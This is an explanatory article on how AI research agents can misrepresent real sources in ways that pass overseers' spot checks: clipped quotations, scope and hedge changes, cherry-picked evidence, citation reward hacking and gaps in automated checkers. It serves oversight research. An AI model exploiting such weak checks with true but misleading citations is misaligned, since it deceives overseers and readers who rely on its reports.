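# Strategic misrepresentation of sources by AI models under spot checks

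## What is a source check, and when is misrepresentation strategic?

Misrepresentation of sources is strategic when how or where a report distorts cited material depends on what inspectors reward or fail to notice. This is a concern in AI because developers can train a report-writing system, or choose among versions of one, based on whether its citations pass inspection, while inspectors check only a sample of them. Such a system may learn to cite faithfully, but it may also come to write reports that pass inspection and still mislead. It can do this without forging references, by quoting a sentence without the one that qualified it or by citing only the studies that support one conclusion.

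A claim's provenance, support and correctness are easy to confuse. Its provenance is the source, passage and wording it comes from. It has support if the cited passage, read in context, gives good reason to believe it. It is correct if it is true, whatever the cited source contains. A claim can have a clear provenance but no support, and it can be correct even if its citation is worthless.

### How an agent writes a cited report

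A deep research agent is a language model that searches many sources and writes a cited report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces its tools to three: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. The agent searches and fetches until it has gathered evidence, then writes the report from the user's question and that evidence. Products differ in speed and citation style, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), they increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

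Several models often divide the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes three leading open-source systems and finds the same roles in each. A searcher compresses web pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. A fact may be compressed twice before it reaches the final text.

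The reports are long. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), reports by Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research averaged 111 "effective citations" each. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that one report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements and that a hard one can take hours to settle. Its specialists checked only about 40 claims per report, but the benchmark of 944 claims still took more than 400 expert-hours.

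Huang and colleagues built an automated checker, cheaper than a human one, that searches the literature afresh for each claim. It costs an estimated $1.16 a claim, or about $230 for 200 claims, so cost alone does not force an overseer to check only a sample. But the checker agreed with the benchmark on only 83.4% of claims. At that rate it would get about 33 of 200 verdicts wrong, and a person would have to find them.

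So overseers fall back on spot checks. A source check compares one statement with the source cited for it, and a spot check does this for a sample of the statements in a report. The grading scheme of *FundingClaw* (2026), a system of agents that writes grant proposals, includes a small spot check in which the grader picks five key references at random and looks for each in public databases. Four confirmed references earn full marks, so a proposal loses no marks on that item if one of the five does not exist. Human reviewers can check even less. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 76.7% of peer reviewers admitted that they do not check references thoroughly, though only 30 reviewers answered.

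A checker may select a distorted citation and still miss the distortion. Sensitivity is the probability that a checker recognises a distortion in a citation selected for checking. Huang and colleagues gave doctoral researchers a set of claims that included hidden test claims, most of which had been altered to contain an error. Working unaided in their own fields, the researchers judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. That figure includes sound claims, so it does not measure sensitivity alone, but it shows that an expert cannot be assumed to catch every distortion.

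### The school report

Suppose a school authority asks an agent whether a reading programme works, and the agent's report concludes that it does. The report contains 200 citation-claim pairs, each consisting of a statement and the source cited for it. Four of the claims are decisive, meaning that the conclusion would change if any of them were false: that the programme raised reading scores in its largest trial, that the gain lasted a year, that a second trial found the same, and that the pupils in the trials resembled the authority's own. The other 196 cover topics such as the programme's history, staffing and enrolment. The overseer has time to check 20 pairs. If she picks them at random, she will probably miss all four decisive ones.

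The count of 200 depends on how citations are matched to sentences. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) extracts pairs from a report automatically, and it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. A stricter parser would count fewer pairs and leave more sentences unexamined. *DEER* (2025) criticises existing checkers because they typically verify only sentences with an explicit citation, and it traces uncited sentences back to sources cited elsewhere in the report. An overseer who samples only from the 200 pairs will never draw a claim that has no citation at all.

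### Six questions about one citation

The first decisive claim is that the programme raised reading scores in its largest trial. The report cites the trial's evaluation and quotes it: "pupils in the programme made large gains in reading." The overseer can ask six questions about the claim and its source, ordered roughly by how much work each takes to answer.

1. Does the source exist? She opens the link or looks the evaluation up in a catalogue.
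2. Does the quotation match? She searches the document for the words. A simple program can do this as well as she can.
3. Does the passage support the claim? She has to read the sentence and judge whether it gives reason to think that the programme raised scores. On its own, it seems to.
4. Does the context change its meaning? The next paragraph of the evaluation reports that pupils outside the programme gained just as much. The quotation is exact and the support is gone. This is an out-of-context quotation, an accurate quotation whose meaning changes because the surrounding text is missing.
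5. Do the chosen sources represent the evidence? Now she must look for trials that the report does not cite. If several found no effect and the report mentions only the favourable ones, it is cherry-picking: citing evidence for one side while leaving out relevant evidence for the other.
6. Is the claim true? She has to weigh all the evidence about the trial, cited or not, and the answer may still be uncertain.

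This order generally holds, and Onweller and colleagues describe their own three tests as a hierarchy of increasing difficulty. There are exceptions. For example, confirming the date of an election takes less time than reading a 400-page evaluation for context.

Those tests show that citations can pass the easier checks and still often fail the harder ones. Onweller and colleagues had 14 language models write cited reports, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the topic of the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked, but scores on the specific facts ranged from 24% to 77%. (The researchers call this last test "Fact Check", but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.) The judge was another language model, calibrated by hand on 50 to 100 of its verdicts.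 It marked uncertain cases as failures, which lowers the scores, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Even with a generous allowance for the strict marking and the older models, an overseer who checked only the links would have greatly overestimated how often the cited pages supported the claims.

A source can also support a claim only partly. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Under the instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), the judge marks support as "partial" when a source bears out only one component of a claim. The judge also gives separate verdicts on the citation and the fact, and may not use other sources to make up for a bad citation. A true statement with an irrelevant footnote therefore fails the source check but passes the truth check.

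Context has been tested more narrowly. Hirsch and colleagues took snippets that searchers had copied word for word from web pages and had a judge model decide whether the whole page supported each snippet. In the two systems with such snippets, 3.8% and 6.4% failed. To answer the final two questions, the overseer has to look beyond the works cited. Huang and colleagues object to citation checking because a text may support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

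### Real citations beside fabricated ones

Most public discussion of AI and citations concerns references to papers that do not exist. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places that failure within a broader classification of deception. It defines deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, regardless of intent, and classifies it by what is misrepresented, by mechanism and by how goal-directed it is. A model can misrepresent, among other things, where its information comes from. The mechanisms are fabrication (producing false content), omission (leaving out relevant truths) and pragmatic distortion (using framing, emphasis or implication to mislead with true statements).

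Invented references and invented quotations fall under fabrication. A real paper quoted accurately for a claim it does not support is pragmatic distortion, and so is a one-sided choice of real sources. Set against the overseer's questions, the forms line up like this:

| Form of misuse | Mechanism | Cheapest question that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Fabrication | Does the source exist? |
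| Invented quotation from a real source | Fabrication | Does the quotation match? |
| Real source, unrelated to the specific claim | Pragmatic distortion | Does the passage support the claim? |
| Exact quotation, meaning changed | Pragmatic distortion | Does the context change its meaning? |
| One-sided choice of real sources | Pragmatic distortion | Do the sources represent the evidence? |

Fabrication is the form of misrepresentation that an overseer can expose most easily, and the one that researchers have measured most. Shi and colleagues coded 50 deception benchmarks, all of which test fabrication. The three that deal with attribution look for fabricated or inaccurate references, and three others cover pragmatic distortion, but not of sources. None of the 50 therefore tests for the misleading use of a real citation. Tests by Onweller and colleagues, which are outside the survey, fill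 part of this gap because they would catch a source that plainly fails to support a claim. Shi and colleagues also argue, based on incentives rather than observation, that a system deceiving on purpose may prefer true but misleading statements because these are the hardest to detect and penalise.

### Error, habit and planning

Suppose the overseer does draw the pair about reading gains and finds the paragraph about the pupils outside the programme. There are three possible reasons why the report left that paragraph out.

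The simplest explanation is honest error. The searcher may have dropped the paragraph when it compressed the page, and a later model that saw only the summary could not restore it. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone. In AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, 70.8% of the sentences they sampled from the researcher's notes had a content or citation error when compared with the material the researcher had received. Citations can also become less reliable as a model reads more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited page fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic throughout, and the researchers attribute the decline to information overload.

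A habit learned in training can leave the same gap. Developers can turn a source check into a reward by using a verifier, a model that judges whether a source supports a claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a method that splits an answer into claims and has a judge model give each one a recall score *R* and a precision score *P*. Precision measures whether the cited snippets contain key information relevant to the claim. A factual statement that needs a citation but lacks one gets a recall of zero. Each claim's score is the harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and the citation reward is the average over all claims. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did in high-scoring answers.

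A reward of this kind could produce distortion in two ways. The distorted pair may score higher than the faithful one, because the faithful one carries a qualification that the judge treats as weaker support. Or the two may score the same, in which case training removes only the errors that the judge can detect. In both cases, the remaining distortions are concentrated where the check is weak. This can happen even if the model has no goal involving the overseer and doesn't know that anyone is checking, because the scoring alone selects for these distortions. Whether real training has this effect needs to be tested by experiment.

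The general name for the problem is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, applies the term to invented references, which look as well supported as real ones to an evaluator who does not look them up. Naboulsi tried to separate a rewarded habit from inability by comparing questions whose sources exist but are obscure with questions that have no source. A model that invents references only because it cannot retrieve real ones should behave much the same on both. The pattern Naboulsi predicted for a rewarded habit did not appear, although other results fitted the idea, and Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven".

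Shi and colleagues reserve the term strategic deception for cases with evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and selects its output on that basis. To meet this definition in the school report example, the agent would have to be trying to pass, recognize that the overseer would probably read only the quoted sentence, and leave out the comparison for that reason.

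Shi and colleagues argue that error, habit and strategy differ in the best-supported explanation of an output, not in the output itself. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack good information, it may have learned that agreeing with users earns reward, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Error and habit are especially hard to tell apart in a single report, since both can result in the same missing paragraph and neither leaves a trace of intent. Separating them takes many reports, preferably with some variation in what the checks reward.

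Shi and colleagues would classify a rewarded habit as "behavioral" deception, at the opposite end of their scale from planning. Strategic misrepresentation is a broader term than their "strategic deception". It covers both habit and planning, because in both cases the checks have shaped where the distortion occurs or what form it takes. It excludes only errors that would have occurred regardless of what anyone inspected. This boundary is useful to an overseer because distortion can concentrate where checks are weak, whether or not the model plans it. There is also the least evidence for planning. Shi and colleagues list documented cases of strategic deception in other settings, including an AI player of the board game Diplomacy that deliberately betrayed its allies, but they found no systematic benchmark for strategic manipulation of citations.

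## How can an exact quotation misrepresent its source?

An exact quotation can misrepresent its source because the surrounding words help determine what the author meant. In *Wrenching from Context*, Walton and Macagno (2009) explain this using the idea of a commitment, a proposition that speakers are bound to defend because of what they said. Quoting out of context attributes a commitment to someone who never made it, sometimes without changing a word. Readers normally assume that a quoter has left out nothing that would change the meaning, so when a qualification is omitted, they may infer that the source had none.

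When a distortion involves only one source, an overseer who has the document can in principle find it. How much she has to read depends on the kind of distortion.

### The pilot school

The third decisive claim in the school report is that a second trial found the same gains. Suppose it reads, "A second evaluation also found higher reading scores." The report cites a real evaluation and quotes one sentence from its summary, "Reading scores rose in the pilot school." The next sentence of the summary is "In the full trial, the effect vanished." The overseer draws this claim and its citation and works through her checks.

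| Check | What the overseer reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The catalogue entry or the link | Pass: the evaluation is real |
| Text match | The quoted words, located by a search | Pass: the wording is exact |
| Sentence-level support | The quoted sentence beside the claim | Pass: scores rose |
| Full context | The rest of the summary and the trial results | Fail: the larger test found no effect |

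This quotation stops before its qualification, and how hard that is to catch depends on where the evaluators put the qualification. If they had joined the two findings with "but", the checker would only have had to read to the end of the sentence. If the summary had mentioned only the pilot, and the full trial had appeared in a chapter sixty pages later, she would have had to read that chapter, and nothing in the quoted passage would have prompted her to.

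The wording of a quotation sometimes shows that context is missing. Walton and Macagno discuss an internet user whose quotation from the biologist Thomas Huxley began "This is … all that is essential to Agnosticism". The user took "this" to mean the rejection of a doctrine that Huxley describes in the next sentence, but Huxley was referring to a principle he had just stated. A word that refers back to earlier text is a reason to read the preceding lines, and an ellipsis is also a reason to check the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether language models can back clinical claims with verbatim quotations, and their text match accepts a quotation with an ellipsis in the middle. That is reasonable for shortening a long sentence, but the match would also accept a quotation that left out a qualification. Quotations with an ellipsis made up at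 most 7.3% of any model's citations in their test.

The agent could also narrow its claim to "Scores rose in the pilot school." The evaluation fully supports that sentence, so a verifier that judges one pair at a time would be right to pass it. The report would still mislead readers if the agent used the sentence as evidence that a second trial had confirmed the first. To catch this, the overseer has to read both the report and the source and check what the claim is used to prove.

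### Other distortions within one source

An exact quotation can make an author seem to hold a view that they reported only to reject. Walton and Macagno describe a case from the 1996 US presidential campaign, in which a Republican press aide quoted Al Gore as saying "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer." Gore did say those words in a 1992 television interview, but he was describing what some tobacco company scientists would claim "with a straight face", and he went on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer. The quotation passes a text match, and it also passes a support check limited to the quoted words, because they state the claim. A checker has to read from the start of the sentence to establish whose view it is.

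*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, documents the same kind of error in a report by a Qwen deep research agent. The report cites a real appellate judgment about a family's property and states that the court regarded the arrangement as a gift contract. The court actually rejected that argument, which one of the parties had made. The judgment uses the phrase "gift contract dispute" to name the type of case, so a keyword search would have seemed to confirm the report's version. The checker needs to find the court's own reasoning, which may be many pages from the matching passage.

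Some automated checkers now guard against this. After a positive verdict, *CoVer* (2026), a system for verifying claims, checks whether the evidence directly establishes the claim. It rejects passages that merely quote a claim or rumour, as well as evidence about a different entity, time or scope.

A report can also misrepresent a source by applying a real result to a different population, date or measure. An evaluation might find gains among struggling eight-year-olds, and a report might quote those gains as if they applied to all pupils. The quotation would pass checks that the source exists and that the wording matches. It would often also pass a check that the quoted sentence supports the claim, because authors tend to define their population once, in a methods section, and then write only "pupils". To catch the error, the checker has to read that section, the dates of data collection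 and the definition of the outcome.

It is easy to overlook that a claim has changed what its source measured, even when the relevant words are in view. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Nigerians are the largest group of physicians in the United States who trained in sub-Saharan Africa. The cited abstract reports only that their number had grown the most. The model judged the claim supported, mistaking the largest increase for the largest total.

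When an agent paraphrases, there is no quotation to match against the source, and hedges can disappear. In *SemanticCite*, a paper on a citation-checking tool, Haan (2025) contrasts a source reporting that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk "by up to 50% in some studies" with a citing sentence claiming that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction. Zhang and colleagues name two related changes: strength inflation, which makes a recommendation firmer, as when "should" becomes "must", and a causal upgrade, which turns an association into a cause. The hedge is often in the same sentence as the finding, so an attentive checker can catch its removal at the support stage by comparing verbs and quantities. She will miss it if she asks only whether the passage concerns exercise and heart disease. If the caution is in a limitations section, she has to read that too.

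When a source supports only half of a compound claim, citing it can make the whole claim seem credible. *CiteEval* (2025) discusses a cited sentence about network hardware, which states that a hub repeats everything it receives while a switch can identify and direct traffic. The best available source supports the half about hubs, and the model supplied the rest from memory. The source exists, any quotation matches, and a quick reader can find support for part of the claim. The remedy is to split the sentence and look for evidence for each part.

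Splitting a sentence into parts to check it can remove qualifiers that limit its meaning. For example, "Among pupils who attended every session, scores rose and absences fell" might yield the part "absences fell", which is broader than what the report claimed. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore includes a test of whether each part keeps the qualifiers it needs, such as time, attribution, conditions and scope. Without that test, a checker could reject an accurate sentence or approve a part without seeing the limits the original placed on it.

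### Research on contextomy

Researchers who study journalism call quoting out of context "contextomy". McGlone argued in 2006 that it is a "common spin tactic" of reporters promoting a political agenda. Song, Song and colleagues (2023) drew on his account in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, where they tried to detect the practice automatically.

Trained annotators compared the headline quotations in a sample of 2,000 Korean news articles with the quotations in the articles themselves. According to one headline quotation, a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon. In the article, a financial expert had said that the country might end up like Greece if it did not maintain its fiscal health. The annotators labelled this quotation "contextomized" because the new wording changed the meaning. They labelled a quotation "modified" if the editor had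 shortened or reworded it but kept the meaning. The final dataset held 814 contextomized and 786 modified quotations.

The detector, QuoteCSE, represents each quotation as a list of numbers. In training, it learns to give a headline quotation numbers close to those of the best-matching quotation in the article and far from those of the others. A classifier then compares the headline quotation with its closest match. QuoteCSE reached an F1 score of 0.77, against 0.754 for a standard language model fine-tuned on the same task. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the detector flags, and 1 is perfect.)

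For source checks, a gap in the dataset matters more than the score. Song and colleagues excluded every article that contained the headline quotation word for word, reasoning that a simple text match could settle those cases. But a text match would also have cleared the quotation from Gore. Their results therefore cover only altered quotations and don't show how well a detector would find exact quotations taken out of context. More recent tools start from a citation and compare the claim with the cited document, so they at least have access to the missing context.

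### How often people misrepresent sources

Error rates among human authors provide a baseline for AI models. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations in the medical literature. They count any claim that an author attributes to a source as a quotation, with or without quotation marks. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval: 14.1% to 20.0%).

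About half of the errors, affecting 8.0% of all quotations, are major, which usually means the source does not support the claim at all. In one early study, authors made strong claims about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also counts secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper.

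The studies go back to the 1980s and show no improvement. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier review by Jergas and Baethge (2015), put the total error rate higher, at 25.4%, but many studies counted references without counting how often an author used each one, which inflates the rate. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this, the older set of studies gave 17.0%. Individual studies still differ so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Accuracy is similar in psychology, where a study cited by Huang, Zhang and colleagues classed only 81.2% of 3,347 journal citations as accurate.

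At the pooled medical rates, a human author's report with 200 citation-claim pairs would contain about 34 faulty ones, 16 of them serious. An overseer who finds a few distortions in the school report therefore does not yet have evidence of strategic misrepresentation. Baethge and Jergas suggest ordinary causes for such errors, such as time pressure, misreading, and revisions that leave old references in place.

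### How often language models do it

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums. The language model GPT-4o-mini compared 761,495 citing sentences with the pages they cited and scored each on a five-level scale, intended to separate full support from intermediate distortions such as a missing qualifier or a reversed direction. It gave 30.6% of the citations one of the two lowest scores. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst performer.

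These rates are not directly comparable with those for medical authors, who cited journal articles and whose errors were judged by human readers. Most citations were either fully supported or fully fabricated, meaning that the cited page did not contain the claim. This suggests that subtle distortions are a small part of the problem. However, GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and any dropped qualifier it missed would have counted as full support. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators on samples, so such misses probably do not explain the whole pattern.

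Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a different task. They gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 synthetic questions, and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached quotations to 98.0% of its claims, and all its quotations matched the source. But the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In nearly all of Opus 5's failures, the quotation partially supported the claim.

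Most of those partially supported claims included something their quotations did not. Of 401 shortfalls by Opus 5, the judge classed 347 as unsupported additions, 40 as strength inflation, 9 as scope inflation and 5 as causal upgrades. In one case the model advised starting low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning the week. Longer sentences were less often fully supported, though length did not explain the whole difference between models.

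A quotation that only partly supports a claim does not necessarily distort its source. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections again for evidence that would complete the partly supported claims. The share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, so Opus 5 had often read the evidence but quoted too little of it. The test can also miss distortions, because its judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotations. Given the sentence about the pilot school, the judge could not have detected that the effect later vanished.

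### What a grade of partial support can separate

If the only verdicts are "supported" and "unsupported", neither fits a claim that is right in substance but stated too strongly or too weakly. Haan's SemanticCite therefore uses four classes. "Supported" means that the claim agrees with the source and leaves out nothing important. "Partially supported" means that the source contains the core of the claim, but the claim omits a qualification or some context. "Unsupported" means that the claim contradicts the source, seriously misrepresents it or has no basis in it. "Uncertain" means that the evidence does not settle the matter.

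The classes distinguish degrees of mismatch better than forms. Haan's illustrations include three overstatements that all omit a hedge but fall into different classes. The claim that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in risk is "partially supported". The claim that coffee cures cancer, citing a source on possible and inconclusive benefits, is "unsupported". The claim that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis, citing a source on varying effectiveness, is "uncertain". Conversely, a dropped caveat and a change of scope could both be classed as "partially supported", and the overseer would have to read the tool's written reasoning to learn which had occurred.

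The tool is further limited by how little of the source it passes to the model that gives the verdict. It cuts the source into chunks of 512 characters, retrieves candidates by meaning and by keyword, and passes on the three most relevant, which is about 1,500 characters of a document that may have hundreds of thousands. If the null result of the full trial is in the chunk that ranks fourth, it cannot affect the verdict. The tool also strips attributions before checking, so "Smith found that X" becomes "X". This makes the claim easier to search for, but the tool then cannot check who held the view, which is the central question in both the Gore quotation and the Chinese judgment.

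On 112 test citations, the best of three fine-tuned models chose the right class 66% of the time. Its weighted accuracy was higher, about 84%, because that measure penalises near misses lightly. Confusing "supported" with "partially supported" receives only a third of the maximum penalty, but this error matters most to an overseer looking for missing qualifications. The best macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, was about 50%, so performance on at least one class was much worse than the overall accuracy suggests. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels treated as correct, and it also worked from retrieved snippets, so agreement with those labels cannot show that a tool would notice a qualification elsewhere in the document.

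Huang, Zhang and colleagues merged partly substantiated and unsubstantiated citations into one error class because they considered finer distinctions hard to draw in practice. The best F1 score for the corresponding class was about 86% on short scientific claims paired with abstracts, but no method reached 30% on 222 real citations from leading science journals. When they gave one model the whole cited paper instead of the abstract and ten selected sentences, its score for the error class fell from 19% to 11%. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the set of real citations is small, but the result gives reason to doubt that more context always improves a model's reading of a source.

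Developers also differ in how they count partial support. The judge in *InsightRAG* (2026), a system that writes scientific surveys, reads the complete cited paper, which removes the problem of retrieval. Its instructions classify a claim as partially supported if the paper supports only part of the claim or if the claim overstates the paper. The published "Supported" rate includes both full and partial support, so an overstated claim counts as a success. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, counting partial support raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that had support from 37.1% to 97.7%.

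## How can a report mislead when every citation is accurate?

A report can mislead with accurate citations by cherry-picking, which means leaving out sources that give evidence against its conclusion. Unlike a clipped quotation, cherry-picking doesn't misrepresent any cited source, so the overseer could read every one in full and find nothing wrong.

Suppose researchers have published 20 relevant studies of the reading programme, of which 6 favour it and 14 count against it. This time the school report cites only the 6, describes each one faithfully with its qualifications, and concludes that the programme works. All six pairs pass, but the overseer reads only favourable studies, which make up 30% of those published.

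No pair is faulty, so she will find nothing whether she checks one or all six, however high her sensitivity is. If only six studies of the programme existed and all were favourable, an honest agent could write the same report, word for word, and its pairs would get the same verdicts. The only difference is that the misleading report omits 14 studies.

If she knew about those 14, the choice of sources would look very odd. An agent picking 6 of the 20 studies at random would pick exactly the 6 favourable ones once in 38,760 tries, on average. These odds practically rule out chance, but they don't show that the agent meant to mislead, because a search engine that ranks favourable studies first could produce the same six.

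A careful reader may still find hints in the report and its sources that studies were left out. One of the six studies may discuss earlier trials that found no gain. The report may also make a claim about the research as a whole, such as "studies show that the programme works", which six studies cannot support if there are 14 others.

### Checking a claim against the wider literature

Huang and colleagues built a checker that looks beyond the cited source. Under their standard, a sentence is supported only if sources back every factual part of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part. "The programme raises reading scores" would fail this test if 14 comparable studies found otherwise.

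In one of their examples, an accurate citation gives an outdated picture. An older benchmark labelled as true a claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supplied as evidence supports this, with a relative risk of 0.83 for current users compared with non-users. The checker rejected the claim because newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The findings conflict only partly, since the older work measured serious acute events and the newer work measured a broader range of disease. Still, someone who saw only the older paper would not know there was newer evidence to weigh against it.

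A wider search for each claim can still miss a misleading report. "Pupils in the northern trial gained four months of reading age" can be true, and so can five similar sentences about five other trials. Each would meet the stricter standard, because the other 14 studies do not contradict what happened in these six. Only the general conclusion would fail, and the overseer would have to select that sentence for checking.

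Huang and colleagues' results also don't show how common cherry-picking is. Excluding the errors they planted, 27.0% of the claims in their test set lacked support, but that figure combines claims that other evidence contradicts with claims whose evidence is missing or inconclusive. They also deliberately favoured important and risky claims when choosing the sample.

### How a search becomes one-sided

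An agent can end up with six favourable studies without rejecting an unfavourable one. It may read a favourable study first, base its next searches on that study, find more like it and stop before it reaches any counterevidence. The report would then be a fair summary of what the agent had read.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, looked for this kind of early commitment in failed searches. They drew 300 problems from each of several benchmarks and labelled every failed run by the earliest stage at which it could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, where a question gives scattered clues to an obscure answer, about 78% of failures occurred during exploration, before the agent had found a reliable direction. On GAIA, the figure was about 6%, and more of the failures came when the agent put its evidence together. How much early commitment matters therefore depends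 on the task.

On BrowseComp, the runs that succeeded most often investigated specific candidates and switched direction when the evidence was weak. Runs that investigated candidates but rarely switched succeeded only 25% of the time. Zhou and colleagues built a system that proposes up to five hypotheses, investigates each in a separate branch, and compares the evidence for and against them before answering. The system raised one Qwen model's accuracy on a small version of BrowseComp from 46.7% to 60.0%. A majority vote over five independent searches reached 56.7%.

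Most of these questions have one correct answer, so the results do not measure whether an agent gathers balanced evidence on a disputed question. The benchmark closest to report writing, which grades long answers against a rubric, showed smaller gains of 0.9 to 4.9 points. Separate branches could still help with the school report if one of them started from the hypothesis that the programme does not work.

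### The candidate pool and the documents opened

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how far the evidence an agent reads drifts from the evidence available. The evaluator fixes a candidate pool, the set of documents available for a question. Each document has an evidence score between −1 and 1, whose sign shows which side it supports. The target is the average score over the whole pool, and the "Opened Mean" is the average over the documents the agent read.

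If each favourable school study scores +1 and each unfavourable one scores −1, the pool average is (6 − 14)/20 = −0.4, so the evidence leans against the programme. An agent that opens only the six favourable studies gets an Opened Mean of +1.

An evaluator who knows the score of every document only needs to compare the two averages. Xiao and colleagues address the harder case in which the evaluator has scores only for the documents the agent opened. Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), begins with a statistical model that predicts every document's score from features available before the search. The average of these predictions is a first estimate of the average score for the whole pool, including the documents the agent never opened.

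The method then uses the opened documents to correct that estimate. For each one, it takes the difference between the actual and predicted scores and gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to reach. In symbols, the estimate before any smoothing is

*m̄* + (1/*K*) × Σ (*Y* − *m*)/(*N* × *p* × *s*)

Here *m̄* is the average prediction, *K* is the maximum number of rounds and *N* is the number of documents in the pool. The sum runs over the completed rounds. In each round, *Y* is the opened document's score, *m* is its predicted score, *p* is the logged probability of selecting that document, and *s* is the probability that the search would reach that round.

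In a search that opens one document, a ranking that favours the programme might lead the agent to open each favourable study with probability 0.10 and each unfavourable one with probability about 0.029. The agent then opens a favourable study 60% of the time, and the Opened Mean averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, which has the wrong sign. With every prediction set to zero for simplicity, weighting gives an estimate of 1/(20 × 0.10) = 0.5 when the agent opens a favourable study and −1.75 when it opens an unfavourable one. Over many searches, these estimates average 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.75 = −0.4, the correct value for the pool.

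The stopping probability works the same way. If half of all searches stop after the first document, a document opened in the second round counts double, because it also represents the searches that had already stopped.

Xiao and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor, provided that the logged probabilities are correct and the agent had some chance of opening every document and reaching every round. The estimate for a single search can still be far off. In the example, it is either 0.5 or −1.75, and −1.75 is outside the scale. CESS therefore moves the estimate part of the way towards the prediction and limits it to possible values. This makes the estimate steadier, but it is no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

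If the agent had no chance of opening some documents, CESS reports a range for the pool average. Suppose the search tool could never return the 14 unfavourable studies. The other six contribute 0.3 to the average, and those 14 could contribute anything from −0.7 to +0.7, so the range runs from −0.4 to 1. It contains the true value but is too wide to show whether the programme works.

### What the correction achieved

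Xiao and colleagues first tested CESS on 200 questions from MS2, a benchmark built from systematic reviews of medical studies. The pools for these questions contained 3,169 studies in all. A study's score was the probability that it had found a significant increase in the outcome, minus the probability that it had found a significant decrease. Two language models each searched every pool in three document orders, with four rounds per search, for a total of 1,200 searches.

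The second test used Open Deep Research, a public agent, on 36 debate claims from the PERSPECTRUM dataset. The agent still planned its research, wrote its queries and wrote the reports, but the researchers replaced its search tool with one that covered a fixed collection and recorded every selection probability. They ran each claim three times in each of two document orders, for a total of 216 searches. The main analysis used the first two documents from each search.

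In the table, error is the average distance from the pool average. Order dependence is how much an estimate changes when supporting documents come first instead of opposing ones. (Xiao and colleagues call this "ranking sensitivity", which has nothing to do with a checker's sensitivity.)

| Measure | Method | MS2 | Public agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Error | Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0.240 |
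| Error | CESS | 0.158 | 0.229 |
| Order dependence | Opened Mean | 0.245 | 0.585 |
| Order dependence | Prediction alone | 0 | 0 |
| Order dependence | CESS | 0.148 | 0.075 |

On MS2, CESS reduced error by 9.2% and order dependence by 39.4% compared with the Opened Mean. With the public agent, it reduced error by 60.1% and order dependence by 87.2%. CESS put the public agent's evidence in the wrong category (for, against or neutral) 31.0% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the Opened Mean.

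Most of the 60.1% reduction in error does not come from the logs, because prediction alone, which ignores everything the agent read, reduced the error by 58%. On MS2, however, prediction alone did worse than the Opened Mean, so the documents the agent read did contribute there.

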